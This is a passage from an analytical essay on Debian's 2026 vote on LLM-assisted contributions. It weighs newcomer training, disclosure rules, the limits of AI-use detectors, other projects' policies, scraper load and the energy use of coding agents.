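Richter objects that guiding an AI agent teaches nobody, whereas guiding a junior contributor can produce a future maintainer. If a sponsor spends an hour correcting a beginner's copyright file, the beginner may get the next ten right and eventually sponsor someone else. If the beginner only passes the correction on to a model, the same hour yields one good file. Debian could put its common corrections into written instructions for agents, which might save time but would not train anyone to take over a package when its maintainer leaves.

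Hertzog's reply is mostly about how many newcomers Debian attracts. He does not want Debian to put off those who learn with LLMs by making a choice that "might be hard to stand by in the long term". Mahinovs objects that Geiger assumes all future contributions will be careless one-off submissions from which nobody learns.

The curl project offers some support for Hertzog. By late November 2026, it had accepted code from more than 200 people that year, a record, and five of the fourteen people who had made at least ten changes were newcomers. Stenberg (2026) writes in *Daniel's week*, November 21, 2026, that many of these contributors clearly had help from AI. He was spending more of his time on reviews but thought this was good because it enlarged the team. AI may not have been the only cause, since making minor security problems public had also given newcomers more tasks to choose from.

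Stenberg had been less cheerful a month earlier, in *Daniel's week* of October 24, 2026. He complained about contributors who pasted in long AI-written explanations, and suspected that some did not understand the change their agent had made. The project responded by limiting each contributor to two open pull requests at a time, whether or not they used AI. Debian could adopt a similar limit without settling its arguments about LLMs. A sponsor who takes one package at a time from each newcomer has less to read and more opportunity to ask questions.

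Studies of skill support Richter's view more than Hertzog's. The research that He and colleagues review suggests that experienced programmers remain much better at checking and debugging AI output, that access to AI widens this gap, and that long reliance on it can erode these skills. Another study they cite found that the extra code left maintenance to a shrinking group of experienced reviewers, which is close to what Geiger fears for Debian. At He and colleagues' own company, junior engineers gained about as much output from AI as senior ones, but a newcomer can produce more without understanding more.

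The light review described in *On Autopilot?* could also leave newcomers to Debian with less guidance, since they learn mostly from a sponsor's comments. If AI-assisted work from outsiders gets less scrutiny because it looks competent, newcomers will have their packages accepted sooner but hear less about what they could have done better.

A complete ban would not necessarily train people better. Option 7 would have allowed a beginner to ask a model why a build failed and then write the fix, which is still practice at the work. Under the policy Debian adopted, how much newcomers learn depends largely on whether sponsors take seriously the duty of contributors to understand what they submit. Sponsors can test that understanding by asking a newcomer to explain a line.

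### Hess and the tedious rules

Joey Hess, a former Developer, fears that LLMs will remove the incentive to simplify Debian's rules, because people will be able to use LLMs for the tedious work of following them. This concern would apply even if every contributor were an expert.

The example is debhelper, a set of packaging tools Hess wrote. When Hess joined Debian thirty years ago, a package's rules file was long and full of obscure passages, and packagers often copied one from another package and altered it until it worked. Debhelper first replaced the repeated passages with short standard commands. Later it ran the usual commands by itself, so a typical file shrank to three lines and packagers only had to write the exceptions. Hess considers even those three lines unnecessary. They remained because of what Hess calls a legalistic reading of a policy document, and because removing them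 from many thousands of packages proved impossible.

Hess writes that if LLMs had been available thirty years ago, "I might have just had them generate the rules files". Packagers would have avoided the tedium, but Debian would still have the long files. He sees the same danger today in programs that depend on hundreds of small libraries. Guix, a newer system, can automatically import such libraries from a dozen programming languages' collections, and the results are generally good enough to include. Debian's policies make such imports hard for an ordinary program. If packagers use LLMs to get through the work, Hess expects Debian to become dependent on proprietary software while people still do the dull checking.

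The argument also applies to quality. A three-line rules file gives a model little chance to mix conventions from different decades, and a reviewer can read it in seconds. If LLMs had kept the long files in use, reviewers would still be working with the files where LLM mistakes are hardest to spot.

Hess may underestimate the reviewers, who have more reason to want short files if models produce long ones. LLMs could also make reform easier, because much of the work of adopting a new convention is converting old packages to it, and agents are well suited to that. But debhelper's last three lines survived because people disagreed about what the policy required, and faster editing doesn't settle that disagreement.

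## Whether disclosure can be required and a ban enforced

The policy Debian adopted doesn't require contributors to disclose LLM use, so a sponsor who wants to read LLM-written packaging more carefully may not know which packaging that is. Pogorelec observes that sponsors, the security team and people who rebuild Debian's source packages elsewhere have the same evidence they had a year earlier, which is the diff itself. A disclosure requirement would give them more evidence only if contributors obeyed it. A ban would also depend on contributors obeying it, because reviewers could seldom prove that someone had broken it.

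### "Must", "should" and "encourage"

Neither of the proposed bans has a disclosure rule. Option 1 would have left nothing to disclose, and Option 7 would have let people consult a model without telling anyone. The other six proposals on Debian's vote page all mention disclosure, but in quite different terms.

| Option | Wording | Which uses | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3. Reject as far as practical | "must be disclosed" | Any use for Debian work | Not specified |
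| 2. Allow with conditions | "should disclose" | A significant portion generated or substantially assisted by a tool | Where the intended readers will see it |
| 4. Accept for Debian work | "should be marked" | Assisted work; submitters judge light tools for themselves | Commit message, changelog or similar |
| 5. Responsible use (adopted) | "enourage", "do not require" | Any AI assistance | Not specified |
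| 6. Cautious approach | "encouraged to voluntarily disclose" | "Where appropriate" | Not specified |
| 8. Avoid on climate grounds | "we appreciate the disclosure" | LLM use | Not specified |

Nussbaum's AI-assisted comparison on Debian's website labels disclosure "Required" under Options 2, 3 and 4. The label is clearly right for Option 3. It is defensible for Option 2, because that option permits LLM work "provided" that contributors meet its conditions, including disclosure. Option 4 has no such proviso, so "expected" would have been a better label.

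The choice of verb matters when a contributor does not disclose LLM use. Under Option 3, a moderator could have started disciplinary proceedings. Under Options 2 and 4, a reviewer could have told the contributor that they had fallen short of what Debian expects, though the contributor might have had a good reason. Under Option 5, the reviewer would have had no grounds for complaint. The policy text that Hrončok sent to Fedora's developers in October 2025 defines these verbs using a convention from internet standards, in which "must" is absolute and "should" allows exceptions for good reasons. None of Debian's proposals defines them, so a voter who read Nussbaum's table could have understood Option 2 differently from a voter who read Nussbaum's proposal.

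Nussbaum's February draft asked for disclosure when a significant part of a contribution came from a tool "without manual modification", so a packager could have avoided the rule by editing the output a little. The July version closes that gap by covering work that a tool "substantially assisted". It also drops the fixed label for AI-generated messages and lets contributors choose how to disclose, which would have made AI-generated email harder to filter out.

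The vote was only partly a choice between mandatory and voluntary disclosure. Option 3 lost to "None of the above", but it would also have forbidden LLM-written messages and asked the whole world to give up LLMs, so its defeat is weak evidence of voters' views on disclosure. Option 2 is a better test. Most voters found it acceptable, but when the two were compared, more preferred Option 5. However, those proposals also differ on whether to list the objections to AI and whether to praise its effect on productivity. Developers had no option that would permit LLMs, require disclosure and change nothing else. Disclosure stayed voluntary, but the vote doesn't establish that most members opposed requiring it.

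### What a label is good for

Suppose a newcomer sends a patch that adds 200 lines to lintian and mentions that a model wrote most of them. The reviewer might check whether the new tests would fail if the code were wrong, and ask the newcomer to explain the least obvious part. Mahinovs had this use of disclosure in mind when praising Option 2. The compiler project LLVM also says it asks for labels to help reviewers, not to track which code came from a machine.

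Tracking is a separate purpose and needs a better record. If a court ruled that a particular model had reproduced protected code, Debian would want to find everything made with that model. The Linux kernel's guidelines come closest to allowing this, through an "Assisted-by" line that names the agent, the model version and any specialised analysis tools, but not ordinary tools such as editors. Kernel developers could then search their history for a model by name. In Debian, a line in the changelog, which Option 4 suggests, would be included in the package. A remark in an email to a sponsor would help the sponsor but would not be part of the package. A general acknowledgement like the one in Benencia's July log serves neither purpose.

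Disclosure can also help people avoid AI-generated work, provided they see the label before they open the message. Nussbaum wanted to accommodate members "who want to limit their exposure to AI", and the Rust Project says its members agree that many people find LLM-written code and prose deeply unpleasant to read.

This last use conflicts with the others. A contributor may be willing to disclose AI use to help a reviewer look in the right place, but less willing if the reviewer might then reject the patch unread. Mahinovs raises this objection to Option 6, which encourages disclosure and also confirms that maintainers may refuse AI-assisted work. Mahinovs expects contributors to hide their AI use to avoid "pointless rejection of valuable contributions", such as security patches. Frost's assurance that disclosure is a courtesy does not remove that incentive.

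### The case against a duty

A disclosure rule has to specify which uses of an LLM it covers, and every threshold on the ballot is hard to apply in some cases. Option 3's "any use" could have applied to people who did not know they were using an LLM, since modern translation services rely on them, as Mahinovs points out. Nussbaum's "significant portion" leaves people to decide whether ten lines out of forty are significant. The Rust Project addresses part of this problem by basing disclosure on who sees the output. Contributors need not disclose output that only they will read, such as a summary of a long discussion or a private review of their own code, but they must disclose anything other people will see, even a corrected typo. This rule is easier to apply than Nussbaum's, though it produces many disclosures that no reviewer needs.

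Stigma is a more serious objection. Nussbaum said in February that people who admitted using AI tools came under attack, and a duty to disclose would expose them to such attacks. Developers of a compiler for the programming language Haskell had a similar argument in July 2026. Moritz (2026) wrote that if the project disapproved of LLM-assisted work even from people who met all its conditions, disclosure was "no longer merely about provenance". It would also mark a contribution as the product of a method the project did not fully accept.

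Mahinovs presumed that Option 3 made disclosure compulsory so that Debian could ban people "more efficiently". This is unfair to Jackson about code, because Option 3, Jackson's proposal, would have let people submit LLM-written patches, with disclosure, wherever the maintainer accepted them. Mahinovs was closer to the truth about messages, because Option 3 would have forbidden LLM help with a bug report while requiring disclosure of any LLM use. Someone who had used a model to polish a report could have obeyed the disclosure rule only by admitting a conduct violation.

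A duty to disclose also burdens the people who obey it. If two newcomers send similar model-written patches and only one says so, the honest one may get a slower review or a refusal while the other gets the usual treatment. Reviewers might also assume that unlabelled patches are human work and read the undisclosed one less carefully than they would have without the rule. Debian could reduce that risk by telling reviewers to read unlabelled patches as carefully as before, but then the labels would save them less time.

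### Detection and compliance

No method can detect model use in the shortest changes, such as adding a missing tool to a list, because a person and a model would produce identical files. Longer patches contain more clues, but a contributor can remove them or ask the model to match the surrounding code.

A detector that is usually right would still be a poor basis for discipline, especially under a ban that most people obeyed. Suppose it catches 90 per cent of LLM-written patches and wrongly flags 5 per cent of human ones (figures invented for the example). If *p* is the share of patches that come from an LLM, the probability that a flagged patch really does is

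$$\frac{0.9\,p}{0.9\,p + 0.05\,(1-p)}$$

If 300 of every thousand patches are LLM-written, the detector flags 270 of them and 35 human-written ones, so about one accusation in nine is false. If Debian bans LLM work and all but a few people comply, leaving 20 such patches in every thousand, the same detector flags 18 of them and 49 human-written ones, so nearly three quarters of the people accused are innocent.

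The same arithmetic applies to people who judge by style. The Rust Project tells its reviewers that "style is not evidence" because the people most at risk of a false accusation are those who write English as a second language, neurodivergent people and those who over-explain. Many of Debian's contributors around the world write to its lists in a second or third language. In 2024, suspicions about AI-written membership applications led nowhere because Vaz could not substantiate them.

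How many contributors comply with a disclosure rule is even harder to establish. Calculating a compliance rate requires knowing how many people used an LLM without disclosing it, and projects need disclosure rules largely because they can't count those people. Gentoo, GCC, LLVM and the Rust Project publish their policies without any figures on compliance. Rust will learn how much LLM-written code people declare, because declared changes get a label and appear in a private channel where members discuss the experiment. Its policy also has a "circuit breaker" that applies if LLM-created changes make up more than half of those merged in six weeks. The project then stops merging new LLM-created changes for at least ten days and until the share falls below half. Only declared changes can be counted toward that share, so widespread concealment would keep the circuit breaker from tripping.

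An anonymous survey of Debian contributors would probably give a better estimate of undisclosed LLM use than any detector. It could ask whether they had used an LLM in the past month and whether they had told anyone. Without such data, any claim that nearly everyone or nobody would obey a rule is a guess.

### What other projects do

Debian's members could look at rules from several neighbouring projects. Gentoo's date from April 2024. Fedora's were last reviewed in October 2025 (Brooks, 2025, *AI-Assisted Contributions Policy*), and Rust announced its own while Debian was still debating.

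| Project | LLM-written contributions | Disclosure | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gentoo | Banned, including work made with LLM assistance; upstream code exempt | No rule | No procedure or penalty in the policy |
| Fedora | Permitted | Required when a significant part comes unchanged from a tool | The proposed text of October 2025 sends concerns to Fedora's council by private ticket |
| Linux kernel | Permitted | Contributors should add an "Assisted-by" line | A person must sign and take full responsibility; agents may not sign |
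| GCC | Longer contributions declined, except tests; maintainers may accept short ones | "Assisted-by" line required | Maintainers decline the work and guide the contributor; no penalty in the policy |
| Rust (main repository) | Documentation and comments banned apart from trivial changes; code only by prior arrangement | Required for anything LLM-made that others review | Warnings and possibly a ban for lying; reviewers and moderators handle the rest |
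| LLVM | Permitted after human review, but not for tasks reserved for beginners | Expected for substantial amounts | Maintainers ask for justification; moderators may lock the discussion |

Option 5 has a weaker disclosure rule than any of these projects except Gentoo, which bans LLM work instead. All the projects that accept some LLM work either require contributors to label it or tell them that they should. The kernel's wording is closest in strength to Options 2 and 4. Debian's position on disclosure is therefore unusual compared with these six projects, though holding the submitter responsible is common.

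The Rust Project is also the most candid about enforcement, admitting in its policy that many of the clauses are unenforceable. It says they exist to remove "plausible deniability", so that people must choose between following the rules and knowingly breaking them. For background, it refers readers to the rules against money laundering. A bank asks where a customer's money came from partly because a false answer is often easier to prove than the crime behind it. Similarly, if a Rust contributor denies using a model and later mentions elsewhere having used it, a reviewer doesn't need to prove that the model wrote a function. The project adds that "the optimal amount of fraud is not zero", meaning that tolerating a few violations is better than trying to catch them all.

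Rust therefore reserves its conduct penalties for dishonesty. Someone who breaks the rule on documentation and admits it will probably have to rewrite the text, while lying brings a warning and, if repeated, perhaps a ban. The policy also forbids harassing people for using an LLM. Rust's design is better than Option 3's, which would have made a forgotten disclosure a conduct violation, just like a deliberate lie. Jackson did ask for "proportionate" discipline, so moderators could have treated the two differently, but a contributor who had forgotten once would still have had good reason not to admit it.

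LLVM relies less on finding out who wrote the code. Its developers adopted a formal rule after seeing more "LLM-assisted nuisance contributions" during 2025, according to LLVM's *Add human-in-the-loop policy for tool-assisted contributions*. The policy's basic test is whether a change is worth more to the project than the effort of reviewing it. Work that fails is "extractive". A maintainer who suspects a violation posts a standard reply asking the contributor to justify the change, and suggests making it smaller, simpler or more useful. If the contributor does not improve it, moderators can close the conversation.

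A maintainer can apply most of that procedure without knowing whether an LLM was involved, since a 2,000-line patch that its submitter can't explain wastes a reviewer's time whoever wrote it. But LLVM's test cannot satisfy people who object to LLMs on copyright or ethical grounds, because an LLM-generated patch passes if it is short, useful and well explained.

None of these policies comes with evidence that it has worked. LLVM's policy includes a reason for its adoption but no later count of nuisance contributions. Gentoo's had been in force for more than two years when Debian voted, but the policy page has no information about its effects. GCC will review its rules by the start of 2027. Rust's rules were less than a month old when Debian's vote closed. Nussbaum was right in February that other projects had managed to decide, and Debian could copy their wording, but it could not yet learn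 from their results.

### A ban that relies on good faith

Geiger's answer to the enforcement problem was to trust the community. That answer deserves more credit than the word "unenforceable" in Option 4 suggests, because Debian already takes contributors' word for where their patches come from, and few people think that is pointless just because someone might lie.

A ban would also change what people do openly, even if it never caught anyone using a model in private. Teams could not keep shared instructions for agents in their repositories, and experienced members could not teach newcomers an LLM-based way of packaging. A sponsor who received a model-generated package that the submitter had obviously not read could reject it by citing the rule, without listing its faults. Rust's reviewers use their policy this way when a violation is clear. In such cases a ban saves time without any detector,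 and the careless submitters who cause most of the trouble are probably also the most likely to reveal that they used a model.

A ban would take a useful tool away from conscientious packagers who test everything, without affecting people who ignore the rules. When Gentoo discussed its ban, a participant recovering from a repetitive strain injury objected that it would reduce their ability to contribute, because a model could save them from typing routine text. GCC exempts tools that help people use their own computers, such as screen readers and spelling or grammar assistance, as long as the contributor checks the result. Option 1 would have forbidden any "use or assistance" with no such exception, so contributors who followed it would also have had to give up any of these tools that relied on an LLM.

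Good faith also depends on how many people accept the rule. Allbery wrote in 2024 that Debian is a "big-tent project" whose members disagree even about whether copyright in software should exist, and he doubted that they could reach a consensus on the morality of copyright infringement. Option 1, the ban, needed a three-to-one majority, so if it had passed, it would have had enough support to make widespread quiet disobedience less likely. Option 7 could have passed by a handful of votes, and would then have relied on the good faith of the nearly half of voters who had opposed it.

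Geiger's argument supports compulsory disclosure better than it supports a ban. More honest people should be willing to add a line of text than to give up a tool, provided that the disclosure does not bring them insults or an automatic refusal. Of the projects in the table, Rust has gone furthest to meet that condition. It forbids harassment of people who use LLMs and requires contributors to find a willing reviewer before they submit LLM-written code.

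### Whether a maintainer may refuse LLM work

Option 5 does not specify whether a maintainer may reject a good patch because an LLM wrote it. Options 3 and 6 expressly allow such refusals, but their defeat does not establish that they are forbidden. Voters ranked whole texts, and many may have liked that clause but disliked the rest.

Haber's text is better read as letting a maintainer refuse patches made with a large language model. It sets out what Debian expects of contributors but does not oblige anyone to accept their work. Debian's constitution lets members decide about their own work, including which patches to spend time on. A project that "neither endorses nor prohibits" a tool can have members who avoid it. A submitter could still cite Haber's sentence that generative AI is not subject to special rules, but that sentence is about the standards of the project as a whole, which one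 maintainer's preference does not change.

The answer is less clear for people who act on behalf of the whole project. A maintainer who refuses LLM work affects one package, and a newcomer turned away by one sponsor can ask another. But no new package can enter the archive without the approval of the team that reviews them. If that team rejected every package made with an LLM, it would impose much of the ban that members had just voted down. It has also promised to cite a rule for each rejection, and Option 5 does not provide one. The team could still reject a package if its copyright file was wrong or its maintainer could not justify the legal status of its contents.

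If all the members of a team that shares a group of packages agree to keep LLM work out, they are only doing together what each could do alone. If they disagree, a majority that banned LLM work would be making a rule about how a colleague works, and that colleague could cite Option 5 against it. Someone who thought refusing a patch was harming users could take the dispute to the Technical Committee, which would probably care more about whether the patch was correct than about where it came from.

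Refusing LLM work is also harder in practice than in principle. A maintainer may not know that a patch is LLM work, because Debian does not require the contributor to say. The maintainer can ask, and can decline to proceed without an answer, but a notice in the package's documentation would be fairer because it would warn people before they spent time on a patch. Small fixes are hard to refuse because the maintainer will often end up writing the same thing. For example, if a patch adds a tool that is missing from a list, a maintainer who rejects the patch still knows about the omission and will correct it by typing the line that the model suggested. If the fix closes a security hole, delay puts users at risk. Refusal makes most sense for long contributions, where the maintainer can write something of their own or wait for another volunteer.

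The further statement Hertzog wanted might keep members who would otherwise leave, because it would let them decide that LLMs were unwelcome in "the small corner of Debian that they are in charge of". Such a statement would be easier to agree on than another vote about AI, since it would only require people who use the tools to respect a colleague's wishes. It would also discourage some of them from disclosing their use, which is the effect Mahinovs predicted.

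No Debian team appears to have announced a ban on LLM contributions between the vote and early December 2026. Individual maintainers may well have rejected such contributions without announcing it, because they can decline a patch with a short reply to a bug report and need not give the reason.

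## Whether Debian should take a stand on scraping and energy use

Someone can believe that AI companies are damaging the web and the climate without wanting Debian to issue a statement about it. Hertzog wrote that if he made the laws, he would forbid scraping for training data, and would forbid new data centres unless their owners also built renewable power to cover the extra demand. But he preferred the proposals that allow LLM use. Holger Levsen, who proposed Option 8, disagreed with him less about the harm than about what a Debian resolution can do. Levsen thought that anyone who accepted the harm should treat it as decisive.

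### What scrapers do to public sites

A site's owner can use a file named robots.txt to list the pages that scrapers should leave alone, but scrapers' operators don't have to respect it. Steve McIntyre, an administrator of Debian's wiki, wrote in January 2026 that the operators of current scrapers ignore it. Baumann (2026) calls the file "almost useless these days" in the instructions for a Debian package that blocks AI bots.

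Sites that host source code are especially vulnerable to scraping. A project with 1,000 files and 10,000 recorded changes can have ten million pages, one for each file as it stood after each change, and the server creates most of them only on request. A scraper may follow every link, which makes the server create far more pages than it would for human visitors, who open only a few.

In *What is happening with this "connection verification"?*, Kern (2026) describes three ways scraping overloads Debian's servers. A web server can handle only so many requests at once, so people have to wait when scrapers use all of its capacity. Debian's bug tracker starts a new process for each request, which is slow. Some requests, such as finding who last changed each line of a file, also take a lot of computation.

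Debian's administrators responded by putting a checkpoint in front of several sites that requires a visitor's browser to run a short calculation. Most scrapers could not run it, but search engines could not either. After their operators complained, Debian exempted well-behaved crawlers. Kern hoped the administrators could finally stop spending their time on firewall rules.

These defences also keep people out. Debian's continuous integration service, which tests packages automatically, now requires a login for most of its pages. Antonio Terceiro, who works on the service, called this "a bit sad" in a work report for December 2025 and admitted that earlier versions of its firewall had blocked legitimate contributors. One user lost access from an entire home network because opening the site on a Windows or Apple device could trigger a block. On 1 January 2026, someone learning Debian reported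 that the wiki had blocked them. McIntyre lifted the block and explained that scrapers had started using home internet connections worldwide, which makes them hard to tell from readers.

Other free software projects have had similar trouble. Ryabitsev-Prime, an administrator of kernel.org, which hosts the Linux kernel's source code, estimated that bots were sending about seven million requests a day and using a third of the servers' capacity. Unlike the scrapers Kern described, these bots could solve the site's checkpoint puzzles. The Linux distribution Mageia had complained earlier, in *An avalanche of AI bots is repeatedly taking parts of our website down* (2025). The games project ./play.it went further and closed its code repository to connections over IPv4, the older but still very common internet addressing system. *play.it-action for Debian* (Karamtoth, 2026) explains that Debian's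 tool for finding new upstream releases no longer works for that package, so packagers have to request new releases by email.

The damage is well documented, but its source is harder to identify. The bots at kernel.org look and act like ordinary browsers, and a participant in the discussion under Ryabitsev-Prime's post called AI training only "a best guess" at the cause, based on limited information. Another participant pointed out that coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex already operate automated browsers. If agents cause part of the load, a packager who sends one to read Debian's bug reports adds a little to it directly.

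People who had experienced the problem still saw the vote differently. McIntyre seconded Options 7 and 8, while Philipp Kern, who described the checkpoint, seconded Option 2.

### Data centres and a coding session

Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, according to International Energy Agency (IEA) figures in Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*. That was about 1.7 per cent of the world total, which the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* puts at 28,600 TWh. Data centres' electricity use grew by 17 per cent that year, and that of AI-focused data centres grew by 50 per cent, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*.

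In November 2026 the International Energy Agency warned that data centres' energy demand could double by 2030, as Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) reported. Under governments' stated policies, the agency projects demand of 1,000 TWh, with AI facilities accounting for about three quarters of the increase. Their share of the increase would equal a little over one per cent of the electricity the world used in 2025.

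The effect on the climate depends on where the power comes from. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, cites an IEA estimate that data centres produce less than one per cent of the world's carbon dioxide emissions. But data centres in the United States run on slightly dirtier power than average, because some companies burn gas on site to avoid waiting for a grid connection. Levsen is right that LLM use adds to emissions. The addition is growing quickly, though it is still a small part of the total.

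A chatbot's answer uses very little energy, about a third of a watt-hour (Wh). An agent uses far more because it calls the model at every step, and each time the model reprocesses most of the session so far. AI companies do not publish energy figures for agents, so outsiders estimate their energy use from logs of tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes.

*Electricity use of AI coding agents* (Couch, 2026) derives energy per token from estimates for a typical chat query and applies it to Couch's own Claude Code sessions. In The Climate Brink's *The real energy use of agentic AI*, the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather did something similar with eight weeks of heavy use. *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026), a database of published estimates, uses the midpoint of their two results as its reference value and rates it among its least certain entries. *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (Vartziotis,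 Peranidze and colleagues, 2026) studies one engineer's 42 sessions, which averaged about 18 tasks each. It compares its own method with EcoLogits, an existing estimator that ignores the energy used in rereading.

| Estimate | What it covers | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Couch | Median session | 41 Wh |
| Hausfather | Median session | 600 Wh (250 to 1,200) |
| Bahi | Reference value for a session | 321 Wh (41 to 1,200) |
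| Vartziotis and colleagues, own method | Average long session | About 6,000 Wh |
| Vartziotis and colleagues, using EcoLogits | The same sessions | About 240 Wh |

The last two rows differ by a factor of 25 for identical work, and nobody has checked either method against a meter for sessions this long. Much of the remaining spread comes from how much people do in a session. A packager who asks an agent to add one missing dependency is probably near the bottom of the range. Vartziotis and colleagues also found that starting every task in a fresh session would have cut their estimate by about 60 per cent.

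Hausfather's use would come to about 1.1 megawatt-hours a year, roughly a tenth of what an American household consumes. The engineer's would be about 1.3 megawatt-hours by the higher method. If all 1,045 Debian Developers used agents as heavily as Hausfather, they would use about as much electricity in a year as the world's data centres used every 75 seconds in 2025. These figures leave out training and the experiments that come before it. According to Ostrovsky, those experiments take many times as much computing as the final training run.

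### Whether a small share excuses anyone

One heavy user accounts for about one part in 440 million of data-centre electricity, but if 440 million people each decided that their own use was too small to matter, they could together double the total. Bahi similarly calculates that a billion people who each gave an agent ten tasks a day would draw about 63 gigawatts, close to the average power projected for all the world's data centres in 2026.

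A better approach is to treat a small harm as small and compare it with the benefits of the use that causes it. Hausfather's year of use would produce about 370 kilograms of carbon dioxide equivalent, around half as much as a return flight between San Francisco and New York. A member who flies across a continent to attend DebConf probably causes more emissions with that trip than with a year of heavy agent use.

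Levsen anticipated this comparison and answered that other people's failure to act is a reason to do more. That is a good reply to anyone who uses flights as an excuse, because emissions from one source do not cancel those from another, but it does not explain why LLM use should be a deal-breaker when flying to a conference is not. The best reason for treating them differently is probably that LLM use is growing. People are forming habits with agents now, and companies are building data centres for the demand they expect. Efficiency alone is unlikely to solve the problem. AI chips do about 150 times as much arithmetic per unit of energy as they did in 2016, according to Hausfather, but cheaper computing has led people to use more of it.

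Levsen also wrote of compensating for others' irresponsibility, and that argument does depend on the size of the effect. By abstaining, Debian's members could save at most about as much electricity each year as data centres use in 75 seconds, and only if other customers did not take up the spare capacity. Abstaining would therefore compensate for almost nothing, though it may still be right.

Vernon complained in February that AI companies were trying to make everyone complicit in their behaviour. This is a different kind of objection, because complicity does not depend only on the size of one's effect. Someone who knowingly buys a stolen bicycle does wrong even if the thief would have sold it to the next person. If the companies are taking other people's work and wrecking their websites to do it, a packager who pays for the result is in a similar position, even if the subscription is small.

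The charge of complicity is stronger against individual LLM users than against a project that lets them decide for themselves. In the stolen-bicycle analogy, the buyer's guilt depends on knowing about the theft and dealing directly with the thief. A packager with a subscription deals directly with an AI company, but Debian only receives the patch. Debian would have been much closer to the companies if it had accepted the LLM budget that Levsen opposed in 2025. It also benefits from LLM-written code in the kernel, and still would have under either ban.

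Vernon's charge that Nussbaum's draft minimised ethics still partly applies to the final version. Option 2 lists scrapers and environmental damage among its concerns, but none of its six conditions does anything about either.

### Whether a statement would help

Hertzog would keep concerns about scraping and energy use out of a resolution. He believes that Debian's statements have a "negligible impact on policy-makers" and that the project has grown by focusing on technical excellence and staying relatively far from politics, except in how it treats people.

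He offers no evidence for the first reason, but it is plausible. Governments deciding on data centres also hear from electricity companies, AI companies and local residents, and a volunteer project's view on the climate is unlikely to sway them. Debian helped to get Qt's licence changed in 2000, but in that dispute it could refuse to include the software, and it has no similar leverage over power stations.

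Vernon also wanted Debian to encourage other free software projects, which do copy one another. Geiger borrowed from Gentoo, Spreemann from GCC and Rust, and Nussbaum from Fedora. A statement by Debian could have spread in the same way, although a few dozen projects avoiding LLMs would hardly affect electricity use. A more realistic benefit would have been making it easier for people in those projects to say no to LLMs.

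A resolution would have done even less about scraping. The administrators had already built their checkpoint without one, and a position statement would not deter the operators of bots that ignore robots.txt. Debian could help more by giving its administrators money and volunteers to make the slow services faster. Kern notes that this would also raise the question of how much traffic Debian wants to serve when no person will see the pages.

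In his second reason, Hertzog separates technical work from politics more sharply than Debian has. The Social Contract is a political document because it commits Debian to a position on what people should be free to do with software. Hertzog could reply that this commitment is about Debian's own work, while members have no special authority on the climate. That boundary is sensible, but scraping falls inside it, because Debian's administrators know first-hand what scrapers do. A statement about scraping alone would have been easier to defend than one about the planet, but the ballot had no such option.

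Members are closely divided on when Debian should speak publicly. In the 2021 Stallman vote, the option to say nothing won very narrowly. In 2026 more voters ranked Option 8 above "None of the above" than below it, so most of those with a preference were apparently willing to have Debian take a position on the climate, though they liked Option 5 better.

Critics of neutrality argue that declining to take a side favours whoever is already winning. Option 5 does have that effect, since it lets packagers use LLMs and LLM companies gain customers. But every outcome had effects of this kind, including "None of the above", which would also have left people free to use the tools. No policy could be neutral if neutrality required having no effect on the dispute.

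A policy can still be neutral in a narrower sense if people on both sides could accept the reasons given for it. One such reason is that members disagree, so each may decide. Option 5 mostly meets this standard, but its favourable sentence about productivity does not.

### Running a model at home

In February Nussbaum described the tools as a chain: an agent on the contributor's machine, a company that runs the model, the model, and the data used to train it. Nussbaum called it the worst case when the agent and model are proprietary and the data has dubious origins, and included Claude Code in this group. Nussbaum saw more hope in combinations such as Mistral's Vibe agent with its Devstral 2 model, which people can run on their own hardware. Nussbaum left this distinction out of the draft because it did not seem useful for the vote and no other project had made it.

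The distinction would have met several objections. A contributor who runs a downloaded model pays no AI company for each session and sends it no confidential files. Vernon feared that people would come to rely on cheap services and then be stuck when prices rose, but nobody can raise the price of a model already on someone's disk. Using a downloaded model would also ease Hess's worry that Debian will come to depend on proprietary software for its development, at least if the model's licence is free.

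Running a model at home still uses energy. A graphics card that draws 300 watts for an hour uses 300 Wh, about the same as Bahi's reference value for a whole session. Data centres can also be more efficient, because one server handles many people's requests together (Vartziotis and colleagues assume 16 at a time), while a home machine usually serves one person. However, models that fit on a home machine are generally smaller, and Hausfather estimates that small models use five to seven times less energy per token than the largest ones. Contributors who run a model at home can also measure the electricity it uses and choose its source, which customers of a hosted service cannot do.

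Using local models addresses the objection to scraping less than it addresses the others. Publishing a model's weights does not reveal how its maker collected the training data, and a company can overload Debian's wiki while scraping data for an open model or a closed one. Only a model trained on data whose owners had agreed to provide it would avoid the problem. The energy for training has also already been used by the time anyone downloads the model, although a model's popularity encourages its maker to train more.

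A preference for local models could favour richer contributors, because not every volunteer can afford the hardware. Nussbaum suggested that organisations friendly to free software could host open models for others, which would restore the efficiency of shared servers. Debian would then have to decide which models and hosts were acceptable. Debian has detailed tests for whether a licence is free, but it has none for how a company gathered its data or powers its machines.

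## What happened after the vote

Antoine Le Gonidec resigned from Debian on 29 August 2026, the day the project announced the result. The count had begun just after midnight. According to a membership record from Debian (2026), he asked at 06:29 for emeritus status, which is for members who retire. Pierre-Elliott Bécue, who had written Option 4 but also seconded the ban, approved the request before noon.

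### Le Gonidec's reasons

Le Gonidec had seconded four of the five proposals that would have banned or discouraged LLM contributions. Le Gonidec first sent the resignation message to a mailing list that only members can read, then posted it publicly so that people would know the consequences of the vote. Articles such as It's FOSS's *Debian AI Vote has Divided the Community* quoted it. A longer version appears in Ludditus' *Will Debian succumb to the idiocy of its people?*, a blog post that ridicules Le Gonidec.

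Le Gonidec objects on political grounds, calling LLMs "fascist-backed technology" and neutrality in the face of fascism "active collaboration". Le Gonidec doesn't name the backers or mention copyright, the quality of LLM-written code or the burden on reviewers.

Le Gonidec also complained that "the most pro-LLM of all options" had won. The comparison is fair, since Options 2 and 4 both include reservations about the tools and Option 5 does not.

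A milder permissive text probably would not have kept Le Gonidec in the project. If using a technology means collaborating with fascists, disclosing its use or checking its output does not help. Le Gonidec did not expect any other Developer to follow.

### Haber and Nussbaum on the result

Marc Haber, who wrote the winning text, regretted "the loss of contributors" but thought Debian would have lost some whichever side won, according to Slashdot. Haber thought it was too early for a final decision, suggested revisiting the question in about two years, and hoped members would treat "this mess of a GR" as a warning.

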